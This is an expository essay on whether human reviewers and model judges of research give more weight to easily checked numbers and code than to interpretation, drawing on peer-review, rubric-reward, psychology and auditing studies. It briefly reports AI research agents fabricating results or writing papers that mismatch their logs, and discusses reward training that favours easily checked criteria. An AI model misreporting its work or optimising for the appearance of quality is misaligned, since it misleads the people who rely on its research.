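# How graders of research overweight the parts that are easy to check

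## The parts of a research output and the people and models that grade it

People usually grade research before anyone relies on it. Referees score papers for journals and conferences, supervisors mark theses, and companies that train AI systems to do research score what those systems write. Language models now do a good part of this grading. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, studied all 75,800 reviews of papers under review at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, using labels that mark 21% of them as AI-generated. There is also more research to grade. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, had groups of AI agents work on optimization theory and physical science, and within weeks had drafts and proofs that they expect would take them months to review.

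A common worry is that graders check a research output's figures, code and numbers but skim its framing and interpretation, so an AI system that learns from their scores learns mostly to get the checkable parts right. Whether this is true depends on several separate claims, and first on what counts as a checkable part.

### A 3-point gain

Suppose an AI agent tests a new way of training a small language model and reports that it "improves reasoning". The agent's code runs, and its table correctly shows that the model scores 30% without the method and 33% with it. The benchmark is AIME 2024, thirty problems from an American high-school mathematics competition. The agent ran everything once, with one random seed (the number that determines the random parts of a run, such as the order of the training data or the sampling of answers).

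A 3-point gain on thirty problems is one more problem solved. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models twenty times each, changing only the seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the worst instability on small benchmarks like this one. The agent's gain is smaller than those deviations. Single runs are still ordinary practice. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, uses one training run per configuration for its main results, which it describes as common practice, and adds a repeat with five seeds. The average gain over all its benchmarks held up in the repeat, but on AIME 2024 the spread between seeds was about as large as the gain.

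The example assumes that the agent's table is accurate, so the only faults left are in how the agent interpreted it. Real agents often get the table wrong too. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark study that found fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases it inspected. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 117 agent-written papers with the code and logs behind them. They found mismatches between paper and logs in 5% of the papers by Codex with GPT-5.4 and 77% of those by Kimi Code with K2.5.

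### Four building blocks

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, locate those faults by dividing an empirical paper into four parts: the method (the experimental set-up), the results it produces, the conclusions the researchers draw from the results, and the findings, which sum up the conclusions as a contribution to knowledge. A result is sound if and only if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it. A conclusion is sound if and only if its results are all sound and jointly support it, and a finding depends on its conclusions in the same way. Dycke and Gurevych also assume that every result and conclusion is necessary to what rests on it, so one unsound result makes every conclusion and finding that depends on it unsound.

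| Building block | In the example | Does the level below support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Train with the new method, test once on AIME 2024 | (lowest level) |
| Results | 30% without the method, 33% with it | Yes: the code produces these numbers |
| Conclusion | The method raises accuracy on AIME 2024 | No: a rerun with another seed could erase the gain |
| Finding | The method improves reasoning | No, even if the conclusion were true: one mathematics contest is too little |

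The last row is an example of what Dycke and Gurevych call over-claiming, where the finding would need further conclusions that the paper does not have. Over-claiming is a form of spin, which is reporting that makes results look stronger or more favourable than they are.

A checkable component is a part of a research output that a grader can verify by a definite procedure, such as rerunning code or comparing a number with a table. An interpretive component is a part that requires judgment about what the results mean: the framing, the conclusions, their scope, alternative explanations, and the significance of the whole. In the example, all the checkable components are correct, and both faults lie in interpretive steps, one from results to conclusion and the other from conclusion to finding.

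Dycke and Gurevych argue that only the method takes background knowledge to grade, and that readers can mostly judge from the page whether the results, conclusions and findings support one another. In their own experiment, model reviewers did not react measurably when these links were broken. Their argument fits the step from one contest to "reasoning", which any careful reader can question. It fits the step from table to conclusion less well, because a reader who doesn't know how much AIME scores vary between seeds has no reason to distrust a difference of 3 points.

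People who design grading schemes already draw a similar line. Zhang and colleagues inspected all 117 papers themselves and chose to grade integrity rather than novelty, because whether a reported number matches the results file is a matter of fact, while novelty is subjective, and because conferences warn reviewers against rejecting papers for lack of novelty alone. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, separates integrity filtering, which checks for reproducible numbers and real citations, from epistemic filtering, which tries to assess how credible or valuable the research is. Passing an integrity filter, as the agent's report would, is necessary for good science but far from sufficient.

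### Hard cases

If the agent's two scores are drawn as bars on an axis that starts at 29 instead of 0, the second bar stands four times as tall as the first, though both numbers are correct. *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists truncated axes like this among its misleading designs, along with inverted axes, which reverse the impression a chart gives without changing the data values. Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025), in *Is this chart lying to me?*, built a rule-based checker that reads the positions and labels of the tick marks and flags truncated, inverted and doubled axes, among other things. It does not cover axis ranges that are too wide or too narrow for the trend they show, because judging that takes context. Their dataset also leaves out charts that deceive only in combination with a particular claim. A grader can therefore check whether an axis starts at zero,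 but has to interpret the figure to decide whether the same axis suits what the author says about it.

A correct number can also measure the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how far a test score is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models with 29 experts and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. In one of their examples, AIME, contestants may not use calculators, so the problem-setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a good score may not carry over to problems with awkward numbers. This doesn't make anything in the agent's table false, but it does call into question whether the scores measure "reasoning".

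*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that benchmarks that all measure mathematical reasoning should correlate more strongly with one another than with an unrelated test, such as a geography quiz. Anyone with enough scores can compute those correlations, but researchers still have to judge how much agreement is enough to claim that the benchmarks measure "mathematical reasoning".

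If the agent never tested ordinary fine-tuning with the same amount of computing, its table is missing a row but may contain no wrong entries for a grader to find. Such omissions matter because many reported gains did not hold up when Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated published methods against well-tuned baselines under uniform conditions. Noticing a missing comparison takes knowledge of the field, but once an expert has written down "compares with ordinary fine-tuning at equal compute", a novice or a program can check for it. Whether the agent tuned the baseline properly is again harder to judge.

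### A matter of degree

The missing row suggests that some things are easier to check than others and that preparation can make checking easier. In the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that a task is easy to verify to the extent that everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked. Preparation can help with some of these. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good test cases spare a programmer from reading the code.

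The two faults in the agent's report are at different points on this scale. More runs would largely settle whether the 3-point gain is real, and they take computing time but little thought. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten. But no number of runs will show that the gain amounts to better reasoning.

Grading even the most checkable research outputs takes some interpretation. Mathematicians can now have a computer check every step of a proof in Lean, a language for formal proofs. But Gusev and Bernal Neira, discussing a recent AI proof about fluid flow, point out that reviewers still have to establish whether the statement in Lean matches the mathematical claim.

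A definite procedure for checking something that usually accompanies quality does not check quality itself. Hullman gives the example of a result that holds across many datasets. The result may reflect a genuine capability, or the test questions from all the datasets may have leaked into the training data. A grader can count the datasets, but the count doesn't show which explanation is right.

Checkability also differs from polish, meaning fluent prose, tidy layout and a confident tone. Polish doesn't show whether a report's numbers are accurate or invented. Zhang and colleagues gave their agent-written papers to an automatic reviewer that saw only the manuscripts, and the best-scoring agent's papers averaged 5.45 out of 10, close to the 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR. When AI reviewers could also open the code and logs, each agent's average fell by between 0.42 and 0.86 points. Some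 of the drop may have come from using different reviewers, but the team also read the papers and concluded that the manuscript-only reviewer had rewarded plausible framing without verifying the experiments. Baumann and colleagues found that stylistic rewriting alone raised the scores that model reviewers gave. Both results complicate the worry that graders skim the interpretation, because a grader who does not examine it may still be swayed by how well it reads.

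### Graders, rubrics and rewards

A grader, here, is any person or model that scores a research output, and a model judge is a language model in that role. Many graders work from a rubric, a list of criteria, usually with weights. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the usual arithmetic. Criterion *j* has a weight *w*<sub>j</sub>, the judge returns *c*<sub>j</sub> = 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, and the score is

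*r* = (*w*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>k</sub>*c*<sub>k</sub>) / (*w*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>k</sub>).

A rubric for the agent's report might have five criteria. It gives a weight of 1 each to whether the code runs, whether the table matches the logs, and whether the citations exist. It gives a weight of 2 each to whether the conclusion follows from the results and whether the claims fit the evidence. These last two criteria cover interpretation, which has a nominal (stated) weight of 4 out of 7. The report fails both of them, so a judge who sees both faults gives it 3/7, or 0.43, while a judge who sees neither gives it full marks.

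In reinforcement learning, such a score becomes a reward. The model produces many outputs, each is scored, and the model shifts toward the kind that scored higher. In mathematics and programming, an automatic test can produce the score by comparing the answer with a key or running the code. Gunjal and colleagues show that this is the special case of their formula with a single criterion and an automatic match instead of a judge. A judged reward comes from a grader's opinion. Whether a reward is judged depends on who or what gives the score, so a model judge that compares a table with a log by reading both produces a judged reward, even though the table is checkable.

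*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows what automatic tests of research would miss. The researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing, then had the papers' original authors grade the results. The agent completed all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of its papers, and one of their complaints was that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. A test of the engineering alone would have passed this work. But grading of this kind takes an expert days, which is why the study covers only two papers, and training requires thousands of scores.

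Models can grade research outputs when the real test is impractical. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. The real test of a plan is to carry it out, but that is slow and expensive in machine learning, and much of medicine rules out trial and error. Instead, they had a model extract goals and ten-item rubrics from published papers, and a frozen copy of the starting model graded each plan. This worked reasonably well, with machine-learning experts preferring the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a system for training agents that search the web and write reports, bases half of its reward on a rubric scored by a judge and the other half on format, citation quality and use of search.

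Goel and colleagues accept that their grader's scores are imperfect and require only that they point in the right direction. Random errors meet that condition because they tend to cancel over thousands of outputs, but errors that consistently favour the checkable components would not.

### The argument in five premises

The worry that they do can now be put as an argument.

1. Graders attend more to the checkable components of a research output than to the interpretive ones.
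2. Graders miss a larger share of the faults in interpretive components.
3. Independent graders agree more about checkable components than about interpretive ones.
4. Scores and rubrics therefore give checkable components more weight.
5. Training on those scores amplifies the imbalance, so that agents improve at what is easy to check and much less, or not at all, at interpretation.

The premises depend on each other less than the "therefore" suggests. Reviewers might write little about interpretation and still catch what is wrong with it. They might disagree about a paper's significance because they hold different, defensible views, without anyone being careless. The fourth premise could be true and the first false if rubric writers choose checkable items simply because they are easy to grade. The fifth premise depends only on the fourth.

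Each premise needs its own test. For the first, one can count what reviewers comment on. The second needs planted-error tests, which insert known faults into a paper and count how many of them graders notice. The third needs a measure of inter-rater agreement, the extent to which independent graders give the same output the same score, either raw or corrected for chance. The fourth needs a measure of each criterion's effective weight, the share of the variation in total scores that it accounts for, because this can differ from the weight the rubric assigns. The fifth can be tested only by comparing agents before and after training.

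## What reviewers and model judges comment on

If graders pay more attention to the parts of a paper that are easy to check, they should comment on those parts more in their reviews. Some conferences publish their reviews, so researchers can sort the comments by subject and count them. *Mind the Blind Spots* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) did this for 676 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2024, and compared the human reviews with reviews of the same papers by eight language models.

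For each paper, they started from the meta-review, in which a senior reviewer sums up the individual reviews and justifies the decision. A model extracted the strengths and weaknesses from it and filled in details from the individual reviews. This gave 3,657 points, a little over five per paper. These points don't include everything the human reviewers wrote.

Each point then received two labels from another model, o3-mini. The "target" is the part of the paper that the comment is about: the problem, prior research, method, theory, experiment, conclusion, or the paper as a whole. The "aspect" is the quality that the comment judges: validity, novelty, impact, clarity, or nothing specific. A complaint that a table lacks a baseline, for instance, has the experiment as its target and validity as its aspect. On a test set of 327 points, o3-mini's labels agreed with those of two of the researchers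 at a kappa of 0.81 for targets and 0.79 for aspects. (Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect.)

### Where models and people match

People and models both wrote mostly about methods, experiments and theory, and both criticised validity more than any other quality. Shin and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well they matched paper by paper. For criticism of novelty, for example, precision (*P*) is the share of the papers a model criticised that people had also criticised, and recall (*R*) is the share of the papers people criticised that the model also criticised. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which equals 1 for a perfect match.

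The table averages F1 over the eight models. Its last column divides recall by precision, so a value of 2 means that a model raised the criticism in twice as many papers as people did.

| Subject of the comment | F1, strengths and weaknesses | F1, weaknesses only | Papers criticised by a model for each one criticised by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.9–1.4 |
| Experiment | 0.67 | 0.84 | 1.1–1.3 |
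| Theory | 0.44 | 0.45 | 1.4–2.3 |
| Problem | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.4–1.2 |
| Conclusion | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.9–4.6 (six models) |
| Validity | 0.77 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| Impact | 0.39 | 0.29 | 1.6–3.1 |
| Novelty | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.01–0.16 |

(For novelty among the weaknesses, the paper's text gives an average of 0.126, but the scores it lists for the individual models average about 0.08.)

F1 depends heavily on how common a comment is, so the F1 scores support the premise less than they seem to. By this measure, models match people well on methods, experiments and validity, and badly on the problem, the conclusion and novelty. But if people make some criticism of a share *p* of all papers, a model that makes it of every paper has a precision of *p* and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). People criticised the validity of about 91% of these papers, so such a model would score 0.95, which is what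 the eight models averaged. The eight models also did no better than such a model on experiments, where people found fault with about three quarters of the papers and always complaining would score 0.86. The high scores therefore show that models make the same common complaints as people, but not that they can tell which papers deserve them.

The low scores have different causes. Models really do criticise novelty less than people do. The model that criticised it most often, o1, did so in about a sixth as many papers as people did, and Llama 3.1 405B did so in about a hundredth as many. When either model criticised novelty, people agreed about 65% of the time.

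People seem to have criticised the conclusion in only about 14 of the 676 papers, since every recall score for criticism of conclusions is a multiple of one fourteenth. Of the six models for which the ratio can be computed, five criticised conclusions more often than people did, GPT-4o mini nearly four times as often. They mostly picked different papers than people did. All eight models also criticised impact more often than people did. So the models neglected novelty, and to a lesser extent the choice of problem, but not interpretation in general.

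### Where an objection to a conclusion gets counted

Surprisingly few papers, only 14, had a criticised conclusion, probably partly because of the labelling scheme. o3-mini was instructed to look for the root cause of a complaint and, when a reviewer asked for something to be added or improved, to label the point by that thing. This leaves "conclusion" for complaints about the authors' opinions, such as an overstated claim of broader application or a missing discussion.

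A reviewer of the agent's report on the 3-point gain might write that one run on thirty problems can't show better reasoning, and ask for more seeds and benchmarks. The reviewer is objecting to the step from results to conclusion, but the scheme would most likely count this as a comment on the validity of the experiment, because the reviewer asks for more experiments. The instructions list missing baselines, unfair comparisons and doubts about generalisation under "experiment", and claims without enough evidence under "validity".

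The labels therefore don't separate checkable components from interpretive ones. A comment on an experiment may come from someone who compared two numbers in a table or from someone who thought hard about other explanations for the result. The study provides good evidence that models neglect novelty, but much less evidence about whether reviewers or models neglect inference.

The sample is also limited to rejected papers, because OpenReview, which hosts the reviews, holds the revised versions of accepted papers rather than the versions reviewers read. Shin and colleagues found the original submissions of 40 accepted papers and repeated the count. People criticised the experiments in these papers much less often than models did, and models again wrote little about novelty. This fits another of their observations, that models made roughly the same number of points about every paper, with about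 as many strengths as weaknesses, while the number of points people made varied. A model asked for a list of weaknesses may criticise the experiments because there is always something to say about them.

### Newer models

That study used GPT-4o, o1 and other models of their generation, which have long been superseded. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with five models from 2025 and four review systems, which give a model a fixed series of prompts or have several copies of it play different roles. One of these systems is their own Multi-Layered Review (MLR), which reads a paper three times, first for an outline and then for detail, before it writes the review. The team used 300 of the earlier study's papers and the same human comments, so the results are new evidence about models but not about human reviewers.

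Human reviewers still criticised novelty more than the models did, and criticised clarity more than MLR did. When they praised a paper, they were more likely than most models to praise its clarity or comment on it as a whole. MLR and another system, AgentReview, devoted more of their praise to experiments, which Teo and colleagues attribute to reported results being easier to verify.

Teo and colleagues suggest that human reviewers have too little time to verify every technical detail, and so treat clear writing as a sign of quality. They did not test this. If they are right, the premise is wrong about people, because busy reviewers skip some of the checking and write about polish, rather than interpretation, in its place. A more mundane possible explanation is that Shin and colleagues drew the human comments from meta-reviews, and someone who condenses several reviews into a few lines tends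 to write in general terms, even if the reviewers were specific.

The newer models also differed widely. Teo and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each model's mix of comments departed from the human mix. The measure is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. When applied to the aspects of a paper that the weaknesses addressed, it was 0.44 for the older GPT-4o mini, 0.09 for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.49 for GPT-5.1, whose weaknesses still addressed validity far more often than novelty. Not all models therefore share an unbalanced mix of criticism, but it does not necessarily fade as models improve.

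The divergence may depend as much on what the model is asked to write. LLM-Review, a simple system running on the older GPT-4.1, had the lowest divergence on this measure, 0.06. Its prompt includes a request for a section headed "Significance and novelty". The AI Reviewer, a more elaborate system that follows the NeurIPS review form and runs on o4-mini, scored 0.43. The two systems differ in other ways, including the model, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the heading. Still, a heading is easy to add, and Teo and colleagues suspect that models overlook novelty partly because their instructions don't explain the purpose of accepting a paper.

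### The AAAI-26 trial

AAAI, another large AI conference, tested a review system whose instructions did cover these subjects. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers in full review for the 2026 conference received one labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system examined each paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code in the evaluations and correctness stages and search the web in the significance stage. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it, for less than a dollar per paper. The AI reviews gave no scores and replaced no human reviewer.

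The organisers invited authors and committee members to rate individual human and AI reviews by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria. Their largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, where they averaged 0.67 points higher. They were also rated 0.61 points higher for raising points the respondent had not considered and 0.49 higher for suggesting improvements to the research design. But respondents rated AI reviews worse for overemphasising minor issues, by 0.38 points, and for containing technical errors of their own, by 0.22.

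The 320 usable written comments support the same conclusion. The most frequent complaint specific to the trial was that AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly, and nitpicking was another common one. Readers complained about poor judgment even though the system had a whole stage for significance and another for the paper's story. This system's weakness therefore lay more in judgment than in attention, and a rubric that merely gives interpretation its own heading may have the same result.

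The ratings need to be read with caution because taking part was voluntary and everyone knew which reviews came from an AI. Authors supplied about 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. They preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, so the pooled averages partly reflect the mix of respondents. Authors also have reason to resent the human reviewers, who, unlike the AI, scored their papers.

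Of the committee members who answered further questions about the AI reviews, about 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

### Why counting comments is not measuring attention

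Comments record the faults that a grader found and thought worth mentioning, so they depend on the paper as well as the grader. A reviewer who reruns the code and finds that every number matches has nothing to report. A perfect grader of the agent's report on the 3-point gain might spend hours on the code and logs and a few minutes on the conclusion, then write only about the conclusion, because that is where the faults are. Someone counting comments would infer that this grader cares only about interpretation. Shin and colleagues compared people and models on the same papers, which removes the differences between papers but still doesn't count the checks that led to no comment.

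Graders also sometimes notice a fault but leave it out of their review. When Biswas and colleagues planted errors in papers to test the AAAI system, its significance stage identified some that were missing from the final review. Human reviewers presumably do this too, when a form is long or a paper is going to be rejected anyway. The ICLR count leaves out still more because it uses meta-reviews, from which a senior reviewer has already dropped whatever didn't seem to matter for the decision.

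A comment can also appear without much thought behind it. Shin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human reviews, and it learned to criticise novelty about as often as people do. Its overall mix of comments became by far the closest to the human one, with an average divergence of 0.022, against 0.081 for the best untuned model. But its F1 score for matching people on individual papers fell to 0.306, below that of every untuned model. It had learned how often reviewers complain about novelty, but not which papers they complain about. A count of its comments by subject would still suggest that it weighs originality carefully.

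Planted errors test more directly whether a grader has understood a paper. Teo and colleagues had a model rewrite single passages in 257 published papers to contradict the rest of the paper, producing 1,164 altered versions. LLM-Review, whose criticisms were distributed much like people's, caught 6% of the contradictions. MLR's criticisms were distributed less like people's, but a single MLR review caught 28%. Part of that difference comes from the underlying model, since LLM-Review caught 16% when it ran on the same Claude model as MLR.

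MLR also caught 61% of contradictions in a paper's main claims, but only 13% of those in minor supporting details four steps removed from a main claim. This counts somewhat against the idea that model judges concentrate on details and pay little attention to the main message. However, main claims are usually repeated in several places, which makes a contradiction easier to spot, and spotting one takes less judgment than deciding whether a claim follows from the evidence.

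None of these three studies recorded whether human reviewers opened a paper's code or data. A reviewer who ran the scripts and one who only read the results section might both write that the baselines look weak, and both comments would be labeled "experiment". The worry about graders depends on the assumption that they check code and numbers, which these counts can't confirm. Whether a grader opens the files can matter a good deal, judging by Zhang and colleagues' study, in which AI reviewers gave agent-written papers lower scores when they could see the code and logs. Records of which files a reviewer opened, and for how long, would be better evidence of what reviewers check than any sorting of comments.

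### Which graders fit the premise

Model judges told only to review a paper partly fit the premise. Most of their comments concern methods, experiments and validity, and they rarely criticise novelty, which requires knowing other work and judging what counts as a contribution. But the older models criticised impact, and in most cases conclusions, more often than people did. The newer models vary so much that anyone who wants to use a model as a judge would have to test that model with the exact prompt it will be given.

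The evidence on human reviewers is weaker, and most of it goes against the idea that they overweight what is easy to check. Like models, they write a lot about experiments, but they give novelty far more weight than models do, and many of their comments are about clarity or the paper as a whole. The best evidence that they neglect interpretation is the count of 14 papers with criticised conclusions, but that count leaves out the many objections to interpretation that the labelling scheme puts under "experiment". All of this evidence comes from machine-learning conferences, where reviewers expect a new method and a table of results. A referee for a medical journal, where a conclusion may change how doctors treat patients, could well divide a review differently.

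## Why a grader short of time checks numbers before interpretation

A grader in a hurry might check the numbers first for several reasons, though counts of reviewers' comments don't show whether graders do this. The simplest reason is that a number usually takes less time to check than an interpretation.

Suppose a grader of the agent's report on the 3-point gain could make two checks. Comparing a number in the text with the log takes 5 minutes and has a 0.8 probability of settling whether the number is right. Checking whether the conclusion follows from the results has a 0.3 probability of settling that question. It takes 25 minutes, because the grader has to find out how much such scores vary and think of other explanations. On average, the number check settles 0.8/5 = 0.16 questions per minute and the interpretive check settles 0.3/25 = 0.012. A grader short of time therefore does better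 to check the number first, unless a fault in the interpretation matters more than about 13 times as much as a wrong number.

These figures are invented, and the result depends on them. Checking the number first is clearly better when the number and the interpretation are equally important, but if the interpretation is ten times as important, a modest change in any of the other figures changes which one is better to check first.

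| Assumptions | Number check, value per minute | Interpretive check, value per minute | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both faults matter equally | 0.16 | 0.012 | Number |
| Interpretive fault matters ten times as much | 0.16 | 0.12 | Number |
| Tenfold, and the interpretive check takes 15 minutes | 0.16 | 0.20 | Interpretation |
| Tenfold, and the interpretive check succeeds half the time | 0.16 | 0.20 | Interpretation |
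| Tenfold, and the number check takes 10 minutes | 0.08 | 0.12 | Interpretation |

A grader who checks numbers first can still have time for interpretation. With an hour and five numbers to check, the grader has 35 minutes left for the conclusion. Twelve numbers take the whole hour, but on the second row's figures, the grader does better to check all twelve (12 × 0.8 = 9.6) than to skip five and make one interpretive check (5.6 + 3 = 8.6).

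The table also assumes that both kinds of fault are equally likely. Take the two agents from Zhang and colleagues' study with mismatches in 5% and 77% of their papers, and suppose that half of each agent's papers also have an interpretive fault that matters ten times as much as a mismatch. The expected value of an interpretive check is then 0.06 per minute for both agents, while a number check is worth 0.12 for the careless agent and 0.008 for the careful one. A sensible grader would therefore start with the numbers for the careless agent and the conclusions for the careful one. As agents become more accurate, a grader who still starts with the numbers out of habit is no longer making the best use of limited time.

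### Attributes that are hard to judge alone

A shortage of time can make it reasonable to check numbers first, but people also underweight things that take no longer to read, because they can't tell whether what they have read is good. In an experiment in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996), 112 students said how much they would pay a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in KY, and the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the average offers. Students who saw only one candidate offered $32,700 if that was the one with better grades and $26,800 if it was the more experienced one. Students who saw both offered the experienced candidate slightly more, $33,200 against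 $31,200.

Hsee's explanation is that the students knew what a good grade was but had no idea whether 70 programs was a lot. People give less weight to an attribute like this, which is hard to judge by itself, when they see one option at a time than when they can compare options. Graders who score papers one by one are judging without that comparison.

However, the attribute that lost weight here was a number. In another study that Hsee and colleagues describe, 294 students rated an applicant from a fictitious exam score. Without information about the exam, they rated a score of 1,100 at 5.1 out of 10 and a score of 1,400 at 5.8. When they knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, they rated them at 3.0 and 8.3. The agent's 3-point gain also means little without a reference point. Evaluability therefore explains the neglect of interpretation only where interpretation is the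 part without a reference point. This is plausible for novelty, which a grader can judge only by comparing the paper with other work.

The same research suggests a partial remedy. Students were asked what they would pay for a CD player with better sound or one that held more discs. When they saw only one player and its sound quality was given as a distortion figure with no explanation, they offered $212 for the player with better sound and $256 for the one that held more discs. When they were also told the usual range of distortion, they offered $222 for the player with better sound and $177 for the other. Telling graders how much results usually vary between seeds might help them in the same way.

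### Numbers beside words

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether numbers get too much weight. In 21 experiments with over 23,000 participants, some people saw a fact as a number and others saw the same fact in words or pictures. In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between a cheap hotel and a better, more expensive one. Of those who saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of symbols, 51.6% chose the better hotel, compared with 33.0% of those who saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as symbols. Chang and colleagues call this tendency to give numbers more weight "quantification fixation".

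Another of their experiments shows that mixing numbers and words causes the shift. Two thousand people chose which of two engineers to promote, one more likely to advance and the other more likely to stay with the company. When both likelihoods were given in numbers, 27.9% chose the engineer more likely to advance, compared with 32.7% when both were in words, a difference that could be due to chance. The share rose to 44.2% when only the likelihood of advancement was a number, and fell to 21.8% when only the likelihood of staying was. This happened even though participants had a key that translated the words into percentages.

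The researchers think numbers gain weight because they are easy to compare. When they replaced 75/100 and 25/100 with the awkward equivalents 51/68 and 23/92, the preference for the option with the better number disappeared and even reversed slightly. People who felt comfortable with numbers were more prone to the bias, while measured skill with numbers made no clear difference. Researchers are probably more comfortable with numbers than most people, so their training may not protect them.

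These experiments measured how much weight people gave to information when making a choice, so they are better evidence about how graders score than about what graders pay attention to. Participants remembered numerical values only slightly better than non-numerical ones (93.3% against 91.7%), and this difference did not explain their choices. The experiments also gave the same information in two forms, whereas a paper's conclusion goes beyond the data in its table, so a grader who gives the table more weight may have good reason to trust it more.

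### Finding one fault and missing the next

A grader who has found a wrong number may also stop looking. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search". After finding one abnormality in an image, a reader becomes more likely to miss another. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues ran the first laboratory study of the effect, *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (1990). When they added a simulated nodule to images that already contained abnormalities, readers became less accurate at detecting the original ones.

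Experiments in *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) suggest that people stop searching early after finding one target. Sixty people without medical training searched photographs of forests for faint faces. They found a well-hidden face 58.3% of the time when it was alone and 48.1% when there was also an obvious one. Among 18 radiologists, the rate fell from 68.5% to 50.0%. When the untrained participants missed the hidden face, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if it was the only face and 12.8 seconds if they had already found the obvious one. Those who tended to keep looking after a first find found more of the hidden faces.

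*From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews three explanations for why people who find one item often miss a second. They may stop early, the first find may take up attention or memory they need for the second, or it may prepare them to look for more of the same. In a simulated baggage check, for example, searchers missed fewer second items when the two items were alike. If graders behave similarly, one wrong number would lead them to look for other wrong numbers rather than for an unsupported conclusion.

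But the effect isn't always present. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) had 20 radiologists read 64 chest images with and without an added nodule. The nodule no longer made them less accurate or quicker to finish, though it did make them more reluctant to report other abnormalities. In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, added nodules did reduce accuracy slightly, from 0.68 to 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, even though software was pointing out suspicious spots. Similarly, a program that checks numbers might not free graders to think about interpretation.

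Satisfaction of search could explain why graders neglect interpretation, but only in papers where they find a numerical fault first. The agent's report on the 3-point gain has no such fault. The same effect could also lead a grader who first notices an exaggerated claim in the abstract to skip the tables.

### Evidence from auditors

Auditing is closer to grading research than choosing hotels or searching forests is. When a company estimates the value of an asset that nobody trades, its auditors check the calculations and whether the assumptions behind them are reasonable. *Effects of Procedure Frame, Procedure Verifiability, and Audit Efficiency Pressure* (Maksymov, Nelson and Kinney, 2012) cites research, based on interviews with 24 experienced auditors and on inspection reports, which found that auditors put too little effort into checking assumptions compared with calculations.

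Joe, Vandervelde and Wu (2017), in *Use of high quantification evidence in fair value audits*, tested whether numbers contribute to this. When a high-risk client's evidence was highly quantified, auditors planned a smaller share of their testing for the subjective inputs. A regulator's reminder to concentrate on inputs open to bias made them plan more work overall but did not correct the imbalance. Joe and colleagues warn that managers could use quantified evidence to distract auditors from questionable assumptions.

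There is less evidence that a shortage of time makes the imbalance worse. The most direct support comes from an experiment in Braun (2000), *The effect of time pressure on auditor attention to qualitative aspects*, in which auditors under time pressure concentrated on documenting how often misstatements occurred and paid less attention to qualitative signs of possible fraud. Maksymov and colleagues expected pressure for efficiency to affect less verifiable procedures most. They asked 49 audit managers to budget hours for 15 procedures and to rate how easily someone else could verify the quality of each, but the effect they report is a reduction in planned hours overall. Pietsch and Messier (2017) note that time pressure can improve or harm judgment, depending on how strong it is, who is judging, and the task.

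The wording of the task had a more selective effect. When Maksymov and colleagues asked managers to assess whether assumptions were *not* appropriate, instead of whether they were, the managers planned more hours. The effect was about three times as strong for the less verifiable procedures. Most of the managers had said that wording would not affect their planning.

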